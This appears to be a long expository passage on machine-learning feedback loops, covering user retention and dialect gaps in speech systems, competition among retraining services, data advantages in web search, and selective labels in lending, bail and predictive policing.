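The left side measures how much a small change in the mix of users alters the groups' risks. Here $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that combines the slopes of the groups' losses, $\nabla L$, with the curvature of the average loss, $H$. The right side measures how strongly arrivals and departures push the group sizes back toward balance. It is large when many users leave each round (large $1-\nu$) and small when retention falls sharply as risk rises (large $-\nu'$). In the example, the slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side is 4. The right side is 3.44 for $c=1$, so the balance is unstable, and 4.64 for $c=1.5$, so it is stable.

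If the loss is the distance rather than the squared distance, no retention function can make the balance stable, because a majority of one user is enough to decide the answer.

### A simulation that starts fair

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a more realistic task, in which a model sorts people into two classes with a straight line. Each group formed a cluster of points. One line worked well for both clusters, but the line that was best for either cluster alone was right only half the time for the other. Both groups started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and each group's retention rate equaled the model's accuracy for that group.

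At first, training to minimize average loss found the line that worked for both groups. Chance differences in accuracy then left one group with slightly fewer users, and the next model fitted the other group slightly better. On most runs, the smaller group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, the training data contained almost no examples from that group.

"Almost none" must refer to a share of the data, because a group with 50 per cent accuracy and 1,000 arrivals per round still has about 2,000 users. A perfectly served group loses nobody and could approach half a million users over 500 rounds, leaving the other group with less than one per cent of the data.

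The simulation shows that a loop can create inequality from an equal start, without any initial shortage of data. It provides little evidence of how soon that would happen in practice. An operator who retrained every week would need nearly ten years to complete 500 rounds, and the product, the model and the market would probably change many times before then. In the simulation, the operator also trains only on data from current users in each round, so old recordings cannot slow the decline.

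### What crowd workers said about autocomplete

The same researchers then built an autocomplete system, which suggests the next word as a person types, so that they could measure the retention function instead of inventing it. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier research had sorted into African American English and Standard American English by estimating their writers' demographics. They made five training mixtures, with the share of African American English ranging from 10 to 90 per cent. For each mixture, they trained one set of models with average-loss training and another with worst-case training, which fits a model to the hardest plausible mix of examples.

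They then hired 1,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker copied ten tweets in one of the two dialects, using an on-screen keyboard and one of the ten systems. Afterwards the workers rated their happiness with the job from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers treated a "yes" as retention. They estimated the values between the five mixtures and put the results into their equations.

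In the simulated rounds that followed, African American English users had a retention rate of 0.70 and median satisfaction of 3.7 under average-loss training, compared with 0.85 and 4.0 under worst-case training. If these retention rates stayed fixed and arrivals were the same, this group would end up twice as large under worst-case training, because 15% of its users would leave each round instead of 30%. Retention and satisfaction for Standard American English users were only slightly lower under worst-case training.

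This is good evidence that the quality of suggestions affects what people say they would do, but much weaker evidence about whether they would actually leave, because the workers weren't users of a real product. They had used the system for about ten minutes, and the researchers assigned them a dialect to copy, whether or not they spoke it. Someone who finds unfamiliar slang tedious to type may react differently from someone whose own words the system keeps getting wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the later rounds because they judged a full online experiment too expensive.

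The workers' reactions also did not match the loss the models minimised. Under worst-case training, those who copied African American English were happier than those who copied Standard American English. Based on the workers' comments, the researchers suspect that people valued help with slang more than help with common words. In the retention loop, people are assumed to react to their group's risk, but they can react only to the errors and successes they notice. A group with a higher measured error rate may therefore not be the first to leave.

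### Whether people leave real products

The most direct evidence on whether badly served users leave comes from *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study by Apple researchers using records from a working voice assistant. They picked one request from each of about 14,000 American smartphone users, and reviewers judged about 80 per cent of the assistant's answers helpful. The researchers then compared people who had received helpful and unhelpful answers, adjusting for differences in their devices, their requests and how often they had used the assistant before.

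Xiu and colleagues found that an unhelpful answer made people less likely to return to the assistant. The effect peaked at 3.2 percentage points about 24 hours later and was no longer statistically significant after roughly a week. People also used the assistant on fewer of the next three days, but over two weeks this effect was smaller and not always significant. One bad answer therefore seems to delay people's next request more than it makes them stop using the assistant. But a badly served user gets bad answers repeatedly, and the researchers did not measure how the effects add up.

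Their second analysis tests the premise more directly. From a sample of 5,000 users, they picked out the probable newcomers, people with no recorded requests in the first 60 days of a six-month period. They measured how unusual each request was by its perplexity, which is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. For example, "What is the weather" scores 3.3, while "Show me hourly weather forecast" scores 17.1. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful response to high-perplexity requests as to low-perplexity ones.

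In their first month, the perplexity of newcomers' requests was 30 per cent higher than that of established users' requests. The difference gradually disappeared, partly because people with unusual requests left. Newcomers who were active for no more than 30 days had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed for most of the period. Those who stayed also seem to have learned what the assistant could handle.

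These results support a central part of the retention loop, since the people whose language suited the system least were the ones who disappeared from the records. They do not show that the errors drove people away, because someone who asks unusual questions may be trying out a novelty and would have lost interest anyway. Perplexity measured wording and subject matter, and the researchers did not compare accents or ethnic groups.

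Surveys can compare groups, but they rely on what people report. For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of less-studied varieties of American English in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. When asked how they dealt with speech recognition problems, 49.8 per cent ticked "I just stop using it". The figure was 36 per cent on the Gulf Coast and 80 per cent in Tucson, where only 25 people took part, most of them Native American.

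Liang and Wassink probably go too far in interpreting these answers as people giving up the technology completely. All the participants had said they used voice technology regularly, and the option appeared in a list of ways to cope with a failure, alongside speaking louder and doing the task by hand. Some may have meant that they gave up on that attempt, or on one device. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who sometimes give up too.

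In another Apple survey, reported in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) questioned 61 people who stutter and compared their use of voice assistants with the public's. Of those familiar with voice assistants, 32 per cent used one every day, against an estimated 57 per cent of Americans in general. When asked what kept them from using assistants more, 61 per cent said the assistant cut them off before they had finished, and 58 per cent said it didn't understand them well enough.

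Lea and colleagues did not find that people with a severe stutter used assistants least, even though errors become more frequent as stuttering becomes more severe. This is some evidence that errors are not the main reason for low use, but the sample was small, with only 12 people in the mildest category, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some participants also had reasons that better recognition would not remove. Thirty-seven per cent did not want others to hear them talking to a device, and 22 per cent found speaking too much of a physical effort.

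Most older adults in one small study chose to keep an imperfect product. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) studied errors with 15 smart speakers, each placed in a home for four weeks. At the end, participants could keep the speaker or take its market price of $50, and all but three kept it, though that doesn't show they continued to use it.

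People may also keep using a product but for fewer tasks. *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023) found that failures reduced people's trust, which in turn reduced their intention to use the assistant for later tasks. They regained confidence with simple requests, such as playing a song, before they returned to harder ones. A company that counts active users would record no loss, but its new data would contain more song requests and fewer of the sentences the system most needs to learn.

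### Users who stay and change how they speak

Users adapting to a system that serves them badly is at least as well documented as users leaving it. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users to keep a two-week diary about their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke so that the technology would understand them. One participant described speaking very clearly and avoiding slang.

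That proportion does not represent African Americans in general. To join the study, people had to use voice technology at least a few times a month and experience errors that they attributed to their way of speaking. These criteria favoured people who had a reason to adapt and excluded anyone who had already quit. The diary does show what some dissatisfied users do instead of leaving.

The same behaviour appears in larger and broader samples. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 83 per cent of participants repeated themselves after a failure. Outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire was different, 71 per cent slowed down and 73 per cent spoke louder. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) summarises an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which 16 non-native English speakers tried everyday tasks with Google Assistant and reported having to change their pronunciation, tone and speed.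 *Unheard in the Digital Age* (2026) calls such changes "voice masking".

Repeating a request increases the quantity of data. If a third of a group's requests fail and each failed request is repeated once, the company receives four recordings for every three tasks. A badly served group could therefore supply more recordings per person than a well-served one. But the extra recordings capture how people speak just after being misunderstood, and they may not help the system recognize the same people's normal speech.

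In the earlier example, with 90 per cent of users at −1 and 10 per cent at +1, the minority's loss was 3.24. Suppose the positions are ways of pronouncing a sound, and the minority shift to 0 whenever they speak to the device. The next model's answer is −0.9, and the minority's recorded loss falls to 0.81. If one of them forgets to adapt, the loss for that person is 3.61, up from 3.24. The company sees an improvement, although the model has become worse at recognising the minority's natural speech.

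Howard University and Google Research found that speech data contained too little natural African American English because Black users had learned to change their voices when talking to speech systems. Recordings from existing products were also hard to use because speakers switched between varieties of English, so the two institutions collected 600 hours of speech from users in 32 states. This is the clearest sign that users' adaptation can leave gaps in real training data, although the announcement includes no estimate of the lost accuracy.

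Some failures may produce no useful recording. Many assistants start listening only after a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". In Lea and colleagues' survey, 28 per cent of people who stutter said that wake words worked only sometimes, and another 13 per cent said rarely or never. A company that learns only from requests made after the assistant detects the wake word will have few examples from people whose wake words it often misses.

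Adapting also takes effort, which may eventually wear people out. One of Liang and Wassink's participants described putting on a "white voice" for Siri, and another felt "inadequate speaking my own first language". Liang and Wassink also cite a 2022 study by Pospisil and colleagues, which found that about 76 per cent of people who considered the effort and worries of voice assistants excessive would never go back to them. Adapting may therefore only delay when people quit, but none of the surveys followed the same people long enough to find out.

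Many of these speakers would help improve the data. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5 per cent were willing to provide voice samples and a further 17.9 per cent might be. Some expected payment, and agreeing in a questionnaire is easier than recording hours of speech. Still, a company that wants natural recordings from a badly served group can probably get them without waiting for those speakers to return to its product.

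### Users who cannot leave

The retention loop depends on people being able to act on their dissatisfaction. A patient whose nurse records a visit usually has no say over the speech recognition system that transcribes it. *Decoding disparities* compared four such systems on conversations between nurses and Black and White patients receiving care at home. The most accurate one had an average word error rate of 59 per cent and a median of 39 per cent, and few people would choose a dictation app that made so many errors.

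When nobody can leave, the retention rate does not depend on risk. Group sizes then depend on how many people arrive and how long they need the service, so bad predictions do not make a group smaller. The gap in accuracy may last for years, but it cannot widen through users leaving. Patients are also talking to a nurse rather than a machine, so they have less reason to disguise their usual speech. If they agreed to let a developer use the recordings, these might be better training data than anything from a smart speaker.

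Most people are somewhere between these patients and the customers in Hashimoto and colleagues' model. Lea and colleagues note that speech input lets many people with motor disabilities control their computers, so they would lose far more by leaving than someone who can type. They may put up with a high error rate for a long time. In the retention model, staying keeps them in the data, but it also means that a company cannot take their continued use as a sign of good service. Leaving is much easier for customers who have a rival product to turn to.

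### Whether developers train on their users' data

Losing users affects the next model only if the developer trains it on data from the people who remain. There is now good evidence that chatbot developers do this. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policies and related documents from six developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that all six train their models on people's chats. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to train on users' conversations unless they opt out. According to the University of Michigan's *AI Privacy News Roundup* (2026), it also keeps the conversations of people who do not opt out for five years, instead of the usual 30 days.

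Someone who opts out of having their chats used for training can talk to a chatbot every day and contribute nothing to the next version. If members of a badly served group trust the company less and opt out more often, their share of the training data will fall even though none of them has left. Outsiders cannot tell from the policies whether this happens, or how much weight chats carry relative to text from other sources.

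Speech recognition developers have more varied sources. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on recordings and transcripts from the internet, so a person who stopped using Whisper took nothing out of its training data. Lea and colleagues asked 91 people who stutter to record commands and messages, rather than relying on Apple's usage records, and used the recordings to develop adjustments to an existing system. For people with moderate to severe stuttering, the adjustments cut the word error rate from 25.4 to 9.9 per cent. A retention loop is most likely where a company trains its models mainly on recent use of its own product and does not collect extra data in this way.

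Users who leave can affect a product even if its developer never trains on user data, because companies also use that data to test their systems. Xiu and colleagues calculate that if 60 per cent of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return, a survey of active users will find 68 per cent satisfied. Their measurements suggest a much smaller error. The largest difference they observed after a single bad answer was 3.2 points, for which the same formula gives 60.8 per cent.

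Changes in what users ask for may distort the tests more than the loss of users does. Established users have learned to ask for what the assistant can handle, so a random sample of their requests makes it look more capable than it would if they asked for what they really wanted. Xiu and colleagues therefore recommend also testing on requests from newcomers who haven't yet adapted or left. A developer who tests only on established users may choose the version that suits those users best, even if every candidate was trained on outside data.

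## What changes when users can choose among services

In the retention loop, a badly served user who leaves the only provider disappears from the data. If there are several providers, that user may go to a rival and supply data there. The user's group then has less influence on the first provider's model and more on the rival's, and the predictions the group receives may improve. Choice can therefore make the second premise of the argument for the loop false, but small groups do not always benefit.

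### Groups that move and services that retrain

*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models a population of several groups that divide their time among several services. In each round, people shift towards the services that make fewer errors for them, and then each service adjusts its model to reduce the average loss of its current users. The services do not know which group anyone belongs to and do not plan ahead to win customers.

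One rule for the first step is

$$\alpha_{ij}^{\text{next}} \propto \alpha_{ij}\, e^{-\gamma R_i(\theta_j)}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of group $i$'s time that goes to service $j$, $R_i(\theta_j)$ is the group's risk under that service's model, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly people move between services. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, the models stay the same, and a group starts with half its time at each of two services, where its risks are 1 and 2. The group spends 73 per cent of its time at the lower-risk service after one round and 88 per cent after two.

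Dean and colleagues proved that the total risk,

$$\sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j),$$

never rises, where $\beta_i$ is group $i$'s share of the population. When people move, each group's average loss falls or stays level. When services retrain, each service's average loss falls or stays level. Adding up the losses by group or by service gives the same total, so neither step can increase it.

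They also proved that in a stable outcome each group uses a single service, except when several services offer a group its best possible model. A tiny change in anyone's losses would disrupt these exceptions. If one service splits into two identical copies, the slightest difference that arises between the copies leads groups to choose different ones, so the total falls further unless all the service's users already had their ideal model.

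These results require convex risks, which means roughly that each group's loss has a single minimum, so retraining cannot get stuck at a worse one. Large neural networks do not generally have convex risks. There must also be no more services than groups, and each service must have enough data to measure its users' average loss exactly. The results also assume that people who use one service less use another more, although the model can include "no service" as an option that never improves.

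### How the smallest group can stay worst off

Suppose 45 per cent of people are at −1, 45 per cent at +1 and 10 per cent at +3, and the loss is again the squared distance between a person and the service's answer. The table shows one outcome with a single service, two stable outcomes with two services, and one with three.

| Services' answers | Loss at −1 | Loss at +1 | Loss at +3 | Total risk |
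|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 0.49 | 7.29 | 1.71 |
| −1 and 1.36 | 0 | 0.13 | 2.68 | 0.33 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| −1, 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If two services start at −0.5 and 1.5, the groups at +1 and +3 both choose the second. It retrains to their average, which is $(0.45\times 1 + 0.10\times 3)/0.55 \approx 1.36$, while the other service moves to −1. The smallest group's loss is now 2.68, but it would be 16 at the other service, so the group stays. Its loss is lower than it was with one service but still by far the highest. The difference between its loss and the loss of the group at +1 has fallen from 6.80 to 2.55, while the ratio has risen from about 15 to 20. After that the gap stays the same, because no group would lower its loss by switching.

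If the services start at 0 and 2.5 instead, only the smallest group chooses the second service, which moves to +3 and serves that group perfectly. The loss for the group at +1 rises to 1, from 0.49 with a single service, because the people at +3 no longer pull its service's answer upwards. Dean and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 groups, where total risk fell as services were added but some groups' risk rose.

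The starting positions therefore determine whether the smallest group ends up with the best service or the worst. Total risk is a poor guide to fairness here, because it is lower in the outcome that leaves the smallest group worst off. Dean and colleagues show that the worst-off group's risk can be arbitrarily high even when total risk is as low as possible.

The market may not reach the lowest total. The process resembles k-means clustering, which divides points among a fixed number of centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the middle of its points. K-means often stops at a mediocre arrangement, and finding the best one is computationally hard in general. People and companies who respond only to their latest experience cannot search for it.

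Dean and colleagues also simulated six racial groups from California's 2018 census, ranging from 1.2 to 61 per cent of the population. Three services predicted commuting times, and each group eventually settled at one service. The predictions came from real records, but the movement between services was simulated. The researchers cite two real examples of sorting, the different age groups on Facebook and TikTok and the dominance of the music service Anghami in the Middle East and North Africa. They do not claim that retraining is the main cause of these divisions, which could also come from friends joining the same platform or from ordinary competition.

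### When more services do not help

With limited data, adding services can make predictions worse. In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) simulated services that all used the same learning method and started with small random samples of the same population. Each user picked one service and was more likely to pick one that predicted correctly for them. Only the chosen service received the new example. In a test with eight services that predicted income from census data, one came to specialise in men and another in women, without being designed to.

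Ginart and colleagues kept the total number of users fixed, so every additional service left less data for each of the others. In one task, recognising hand postures, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 services. They had less chance of finding one that suited them when there were fewer, and no service had enough examples when there were more.

Splitting data among services hurts a data-poor group most. Under the square-root rule, if the group's members spread evenly over four services instead of all using one, each service's error for them doubles. In Dean and colleagues' model, the group eventually gathers at one service, which would solve this problem. But people who cannot easily tell which service is best for them may stay scattered.

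Companies may also compete for the same majority. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) studies platforms that choose a model from a common pool to maximise their own gains. Adding a strong new model to the pool can lead all of them to adopt it and abandon models that suited minority users better. A small advantage with the dominant type of user can outweigh everything a platform would gain by serving the others. In the paper's example with two platforms, adding the new model lowers users' overall welfare.

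### Services that learn only about their own users

Specialisation can also make a service much worse for everyone else. In the example above, the service that moves from 0.3 to −1 cuts its own users' loss to zero, but its loss for people at +1 rises from 0.49 to 4. Its average loss over the whole population roughly doubles, from 1.71 to 3.40. This does no immediate harm to people who have a better alternative. But if the services are at 0 and 3 and the one at 3 closes, its users face a loss of 9 at the remaining service until it retrains, compared with 7.29 before there was any competition.

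The groups in this example want incompatible answers, so no single model could serve them all well. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) shows that services can overspecialise even when one model could serve everyone well. The paper assumes that a fraction $\tau$ of choices follow habit or loyalty, while the rest go to whichever service has the lowest loss for that user. If $\tau$ is at least one half, then in some markets a service ends up with an arbitrarily high average loss over the whole population, even though one model would serve everyone almost perfectly.

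Suppose two companies predict commuting times, which depend on road distance and ferry crossings. One company's regular users all live inland. Its model can fit their journeys perfectly even if its estimate of ferry time is far off, because none of them takes a ferry. Islanders who compare predictions choose the rival, so the company never receives the journeys that would reveal the error, and more data from its own users would not help.

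Narang and colleagues propose that a company in this position should probe its rivals. It sends them questions that represent the whole population, records their answers and trains on these alongside its own users' data. It can rely on the median answer if more than half of its rivals are good for everyone, or on a single rival that it knows to be good. If all its rivals are specialists, it can still succeed by sending each question to the service that people of that type prefer. With enough questions, the company's average loss over the whole population is then at most a constant multiple of

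$$\frac{p+1}{p}\,\epsilon + B,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the loss of the best possible model, $p$ is the weight on the rivals' answers relative to the company's own data, and $B$ is the average squared error of those answers.

The researchers tested this on 2018 census records of 38,221 people in Alabama, with five services predicting whether a person had a job. When one overspecialised service began probing, its accuracy over the whole population rose from about 60 to 78 per cent, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everyone. In a test with film ratings, probing cut the squared error from about 6.2 to 3.5. The service needed few questions, reaching about 68 per cent accuracy in the census test with five and 78 per cent with 50.

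These results are encouraging for a service that lacks knowledge its rivals have. But the researchers invented users' loyalties by clustering people with similar characteristics. They also gave the probing service reliable information about which rival each person preferred, although probing still helped when some questions went to the wrong rival. Most of the models were simple, but a small neural network behaved similarly.

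Probing cannot provide correct answers if no service can produce them. If every speech recogniser fails on a dialect, the transcripts collected from them will mostly be wrong. This problem would not show up in the guarantee, because $B$ is an average over the population and can be low even if the answers are very wrong for a small group.

### Companies that start with less data

Companies can also be data-rich or data-poor. A company with more users gets more data, improves its product and attracts more users. Hagiu and Wright analysed this argument in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), using a model in which an incumbent and a new entrant compete on price in every period. The winner gets all of that period's customers and learns from them. If learning from one customer improves the product for others, a company that wins once keeps winning, and more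 easily each time.

An entrant can still win the first contest if it has more to gain from future data. Suppose the incumbent has learned all it can, and its data adds 10 to the value of its product. The entrant's data would add nothing in the first period, 5 in the second and 10 in each period after that. If both companies value each period's profits 10 per cent less than the previous period's, the weighted average of what the entrant's data adds is 8.55. The entrant can then win only if the rest of its product is at least 1.45 better than the incumbent's. But if a better algorithm raised the gain from the third period on from 10 to 20, the average would be 16.65, and the entrant could win even if the rest of its product were up to 6.65 worse.

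To do so, the entrant must charge little enough at first that customers accept an inferior product. This is difficult when the incumbent's product is already free, as search engines and many voice assistants are. Hagiu and Wright note that if every price had to be zero, customers would compare only the current products. In both versions of the example, the entrant would then need to be better by 10 in other respects, and its prospects of learning would not matter.

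*Is knowledge power?*, an article by Hagiu and Wright for a general audience, gives several reasons why a lead in data may not last. A smart thermostat soon learns when a household wants heating, so a rival can catch up quickly, and data from one household does little to improve the service for another. Data can go out of date, and rivals can copy visible improvements or find substitute data. Public collections of recordings, for example, have allowed many companies to offer speech recognition. A lead lasts longer when rare cases matter, as with unusual search queries or a dust storm in front of a self-driving car.

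### How much extra data helps a search engine

Web search is a good test of the argument because Google has about 90 per cent of the market and search engines learn from users' clicks. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to follow 43,991 new queries as people began to search for them. They measured how often users clicked on the top result, counting only changes caused by Bing reordering its results. Each doubling of the number of past searches raised this rate by roughly half a percentage point. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

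Better results also seem to attract few users. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. This lowered Bing's share among them by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although the true effect could have been as large as 9 points. When they combined the two estimates, feedback through data increased the effects of other changes on market share by only about 1 per cent. Sharing Google's data left its share of American desktop searches at 88.9 per cent.

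Habit and lack of experience mattered more. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it afterwards. Allcott and colleagues calculate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if everyone paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good both search engines were. Being the default in many browsers therefore helps Google keep its lead, because people who never try Bing do not find out that they might like it. This form of cumulative advantage does not depend on better predictions.

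The researchers describe their estimates of the value of data as more speculative than their other findings. Three of the five had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and one had been a litigation consultant for Google. The estimates are for Bing, which already has a great deal of data, so they may understate what a much smaller company would gain from more data.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, studied the German search engine Cliqz. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results with between 0.1 and 100 per cent of its data on past searches. People then rated samples of the results without knowing their source. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20 per cent of Cliqz's data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still improving when Cliqz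 used all its data, and its results were much worse than Google's.

These rare queries made up 74 per cent of searches in Cliqz's data. A typical one appeared there about once a week, but Google, with far more users, would probably have seen it much more often. Diminishing returns therefore help a small company catch up on common queries long before they help it with rare ones. Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lei, Chen and Sen in which a smaller Chinese search engine lost access to the market leader's data. Clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent, even though it could adjust its algorithm to the loss.

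A data advantage may also discourage investment. In a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller, which Klein and colleagues summarise, user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small company launches a better product, the dominant company can imitate it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors who foresee this do not fund the small company, and the dominant company then has less reason to improve. Allcott and colleagues leave investment decisions out of their calculation, so it could exclude this effect even if their estimates of clicks are right.

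For a data-poor group, the difference between common and rare requests may matter more than the companies' overall market shares. If its members make rare requests more often than other people do, a new company with modest data could satisfy most users in the majority and still serve this group badly. The group would have fewer useful alternatives than there are companies. This is a guess, because neither search study recorded which groups made the rare queries.

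## Decisions that determine which outcomes are recorded

A group's data can run short because its members quit a voice assistant or switch search engines, but also because of an organisation's decisions about them. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from the people it lends to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an organisation records outcomes (labels) only for the cases it approved or sent someone to inspect. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where only the defendants a judge releases have a recorded outcome, which is whether they fail to return to court.

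Unlike the retention loop, this loop doesn't require anyone to leave. Rejected applicants may apply again every year, and the bank keeps their forms, so a group's share of applications can stay the same while its share of known outcomes falls. The loop can therefore affect people who can't opt out, such as defendants. Pagan and colleagues classify departures under the sampling loop and missing outcomes under the model loop. The two loops can combine if people who expect a rejection stop applying.

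Outcomes may be missing for most applications, because a lender can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the American online lender LendingClub, which cover 53,367 loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so repayment outcomes are missing for 86 per cent of the applications. The two sets of records are also not fully comparable, because those for rejected applications give the amount the person asked for, while those for loans may give a smaller amount set by the lender.

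### A mistake that the lender cannot find

Suppose groups A and B both repay 90 per cent of their loans, but a lender has to estimate this from past records. It lends to a group's applicants if at least 80 per cent of the group's earlier loans were repaid. It has records of 100 earlier loans to A, 90 of them repaid, and only 10 to B, 7 of them repaid. In each round, 100 people from each group apply.

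| | Loans to A repaid | Estimate for A | Loans to B repaid | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 of 100 | 90% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| After round 1 | 180 of 200 | 90% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| After round 2 | 270 of 300 | 90% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| After round 3 | 360 of 400 | 90% | 7 of 10 | 70% |

One round of lending to B would have brought its record to 97 loans repaid out of 110, or 88 per cent, and ended the problem. An overestimate corrects itself. If a third group repays only 60 per cent of the time but happens to repay all of its first 10 loans, the lender accepts its next 100 applicants, 60 of them repay, and the estimate drops to 64 per cent.

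B's bad start is partly due to its small record. A group that repays 90 per cent of the time has a 7 per cent chance of falling below the cutoff after 10 loans, but less than one chance in a thousand after 100. After the bad start, A's record grows from 10 times the size of B's to 40 times, while the estimate for B stays 20 points too low, so the gap in accuracy persists but does not widen.

The lender has no sign that anything is wrong, because it expects 10 per cent of its borrowers to default and 10 per cent do. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that an organisation has to evaluate a new system on data collected under the decisions it wants to improve.

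Real lenders score individuals, so some members of B would usually get loans. The records would still cover only people whom the lender expected to repay. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, a model trained on such cases estimates outcomes for a narrower group than the one it is meant for. Here, it estimates how often approved applicants repay, and the lender then applies it to all applicants.

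The resulting error can be as large as the model allows. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example in which every applicant would repay. Ninety per cent of applicants are of one type and 10 per cent are of another. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$. Raising $\theta$ increases the predicted chance of repayment for the rare type and lowers it equally for the common type. At $\theta=3$, the prediction is 95 per cent for the rare type and 5 per cent for the common type.

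Training on everyone's outcomes would set $\theta$ to zero and give both types a score of 50 per cent. But if $\theta$ starts slightly above zero, the lender accepts only applicants of the rare type. They all repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to its upper limit, and the lender confidently rejects 90 per cent of its good customers. The example is deliberately extreme, because this model cannot raise one type's score without lowering the other's. It shows how large the error can get, but the usual error may be much smaller.

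### Evidence from lending and bail

The loop is weaker in practice partly because lenders can learn from one another. Blattner and Nelson, for example, judged rejected mortgage applicants by how they repaid their credit cards and car loans. This works only for people who can borrow from some lender.

Lenders also estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as popular in credit. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults. It concludes that the bank's data do not contain the information needed to correct for the missing outcomes. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that reject inference in a cycle of retraining can raise accuracy while recall collapses.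 Recall is the share of the cases of interest that a model catches. Accuracy can be high even when recall is low. At the German bank, for example, a model that predicted no defaults would be correct for about 96 per cent of the accepted applicants but catch none of the defaulters.

Errors in risk estimates can favour a disadvantaged group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited an American online lending platform using 79,251 loans from 2019. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. The paper traced these differences to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women.

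The platform had repayment records for every loan in the comparison, so missing outcomes cannot explain these errors. Coots and colleagues could correct the errors by adding race and gender to the model, but American lending law forbids this. We cannot tell from the audit whether the platform wrongly refused other Black applicants, because refused applicants have no repayment records. The audit also covers too short a period to test for a feedback loop.

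Bail decisions give clearer evidence that selective labels make real predictions worse. New York assigns judges to cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges therefore provide some information about people whom strict judges would have detained. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* uses this assignment to correct for the missing outcomes, and finds that the corrected predictions are more accurate and no longer discriminate between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The paper corrects one round of training, so it does not measure how the error would have grown over several.

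### Drug crime in Oakland

Predictive policing is the best-known example of this loop. Software estimates where crime is most likely, the police patrol there, and the crimes they record go into the next estimate. The company PredPol adapted its method from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each small square of a city, it estimates the crime rate at time $t$ as

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t-t_i)}.$$

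Here $\mu$ is the square's usual rate. Each recorded crime, at time $t_i$, raises the rate by an amount that depends on $\theta$ and fades at a speed set by $\omega$. A crime that nobody recorded adds nothing, so the formula gives the same rate whether crimes went unrecorded or never happened.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compares Oakland's police records with an estimate of drug use, made by applying a national health survey to a synthetic copy of the city's population. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mainly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The paper then runs PredPol's published algorithm on the records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods, although the two groups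 used drugs at similar rates.

The simulated patrols did not change the crime records in the first simulation, so there was no feedback. In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added 20 per cent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. Because the 20 per cent increase was an assumption, the simulation shows how the loop would work if patrols uncovered more crime, but not whether they do.

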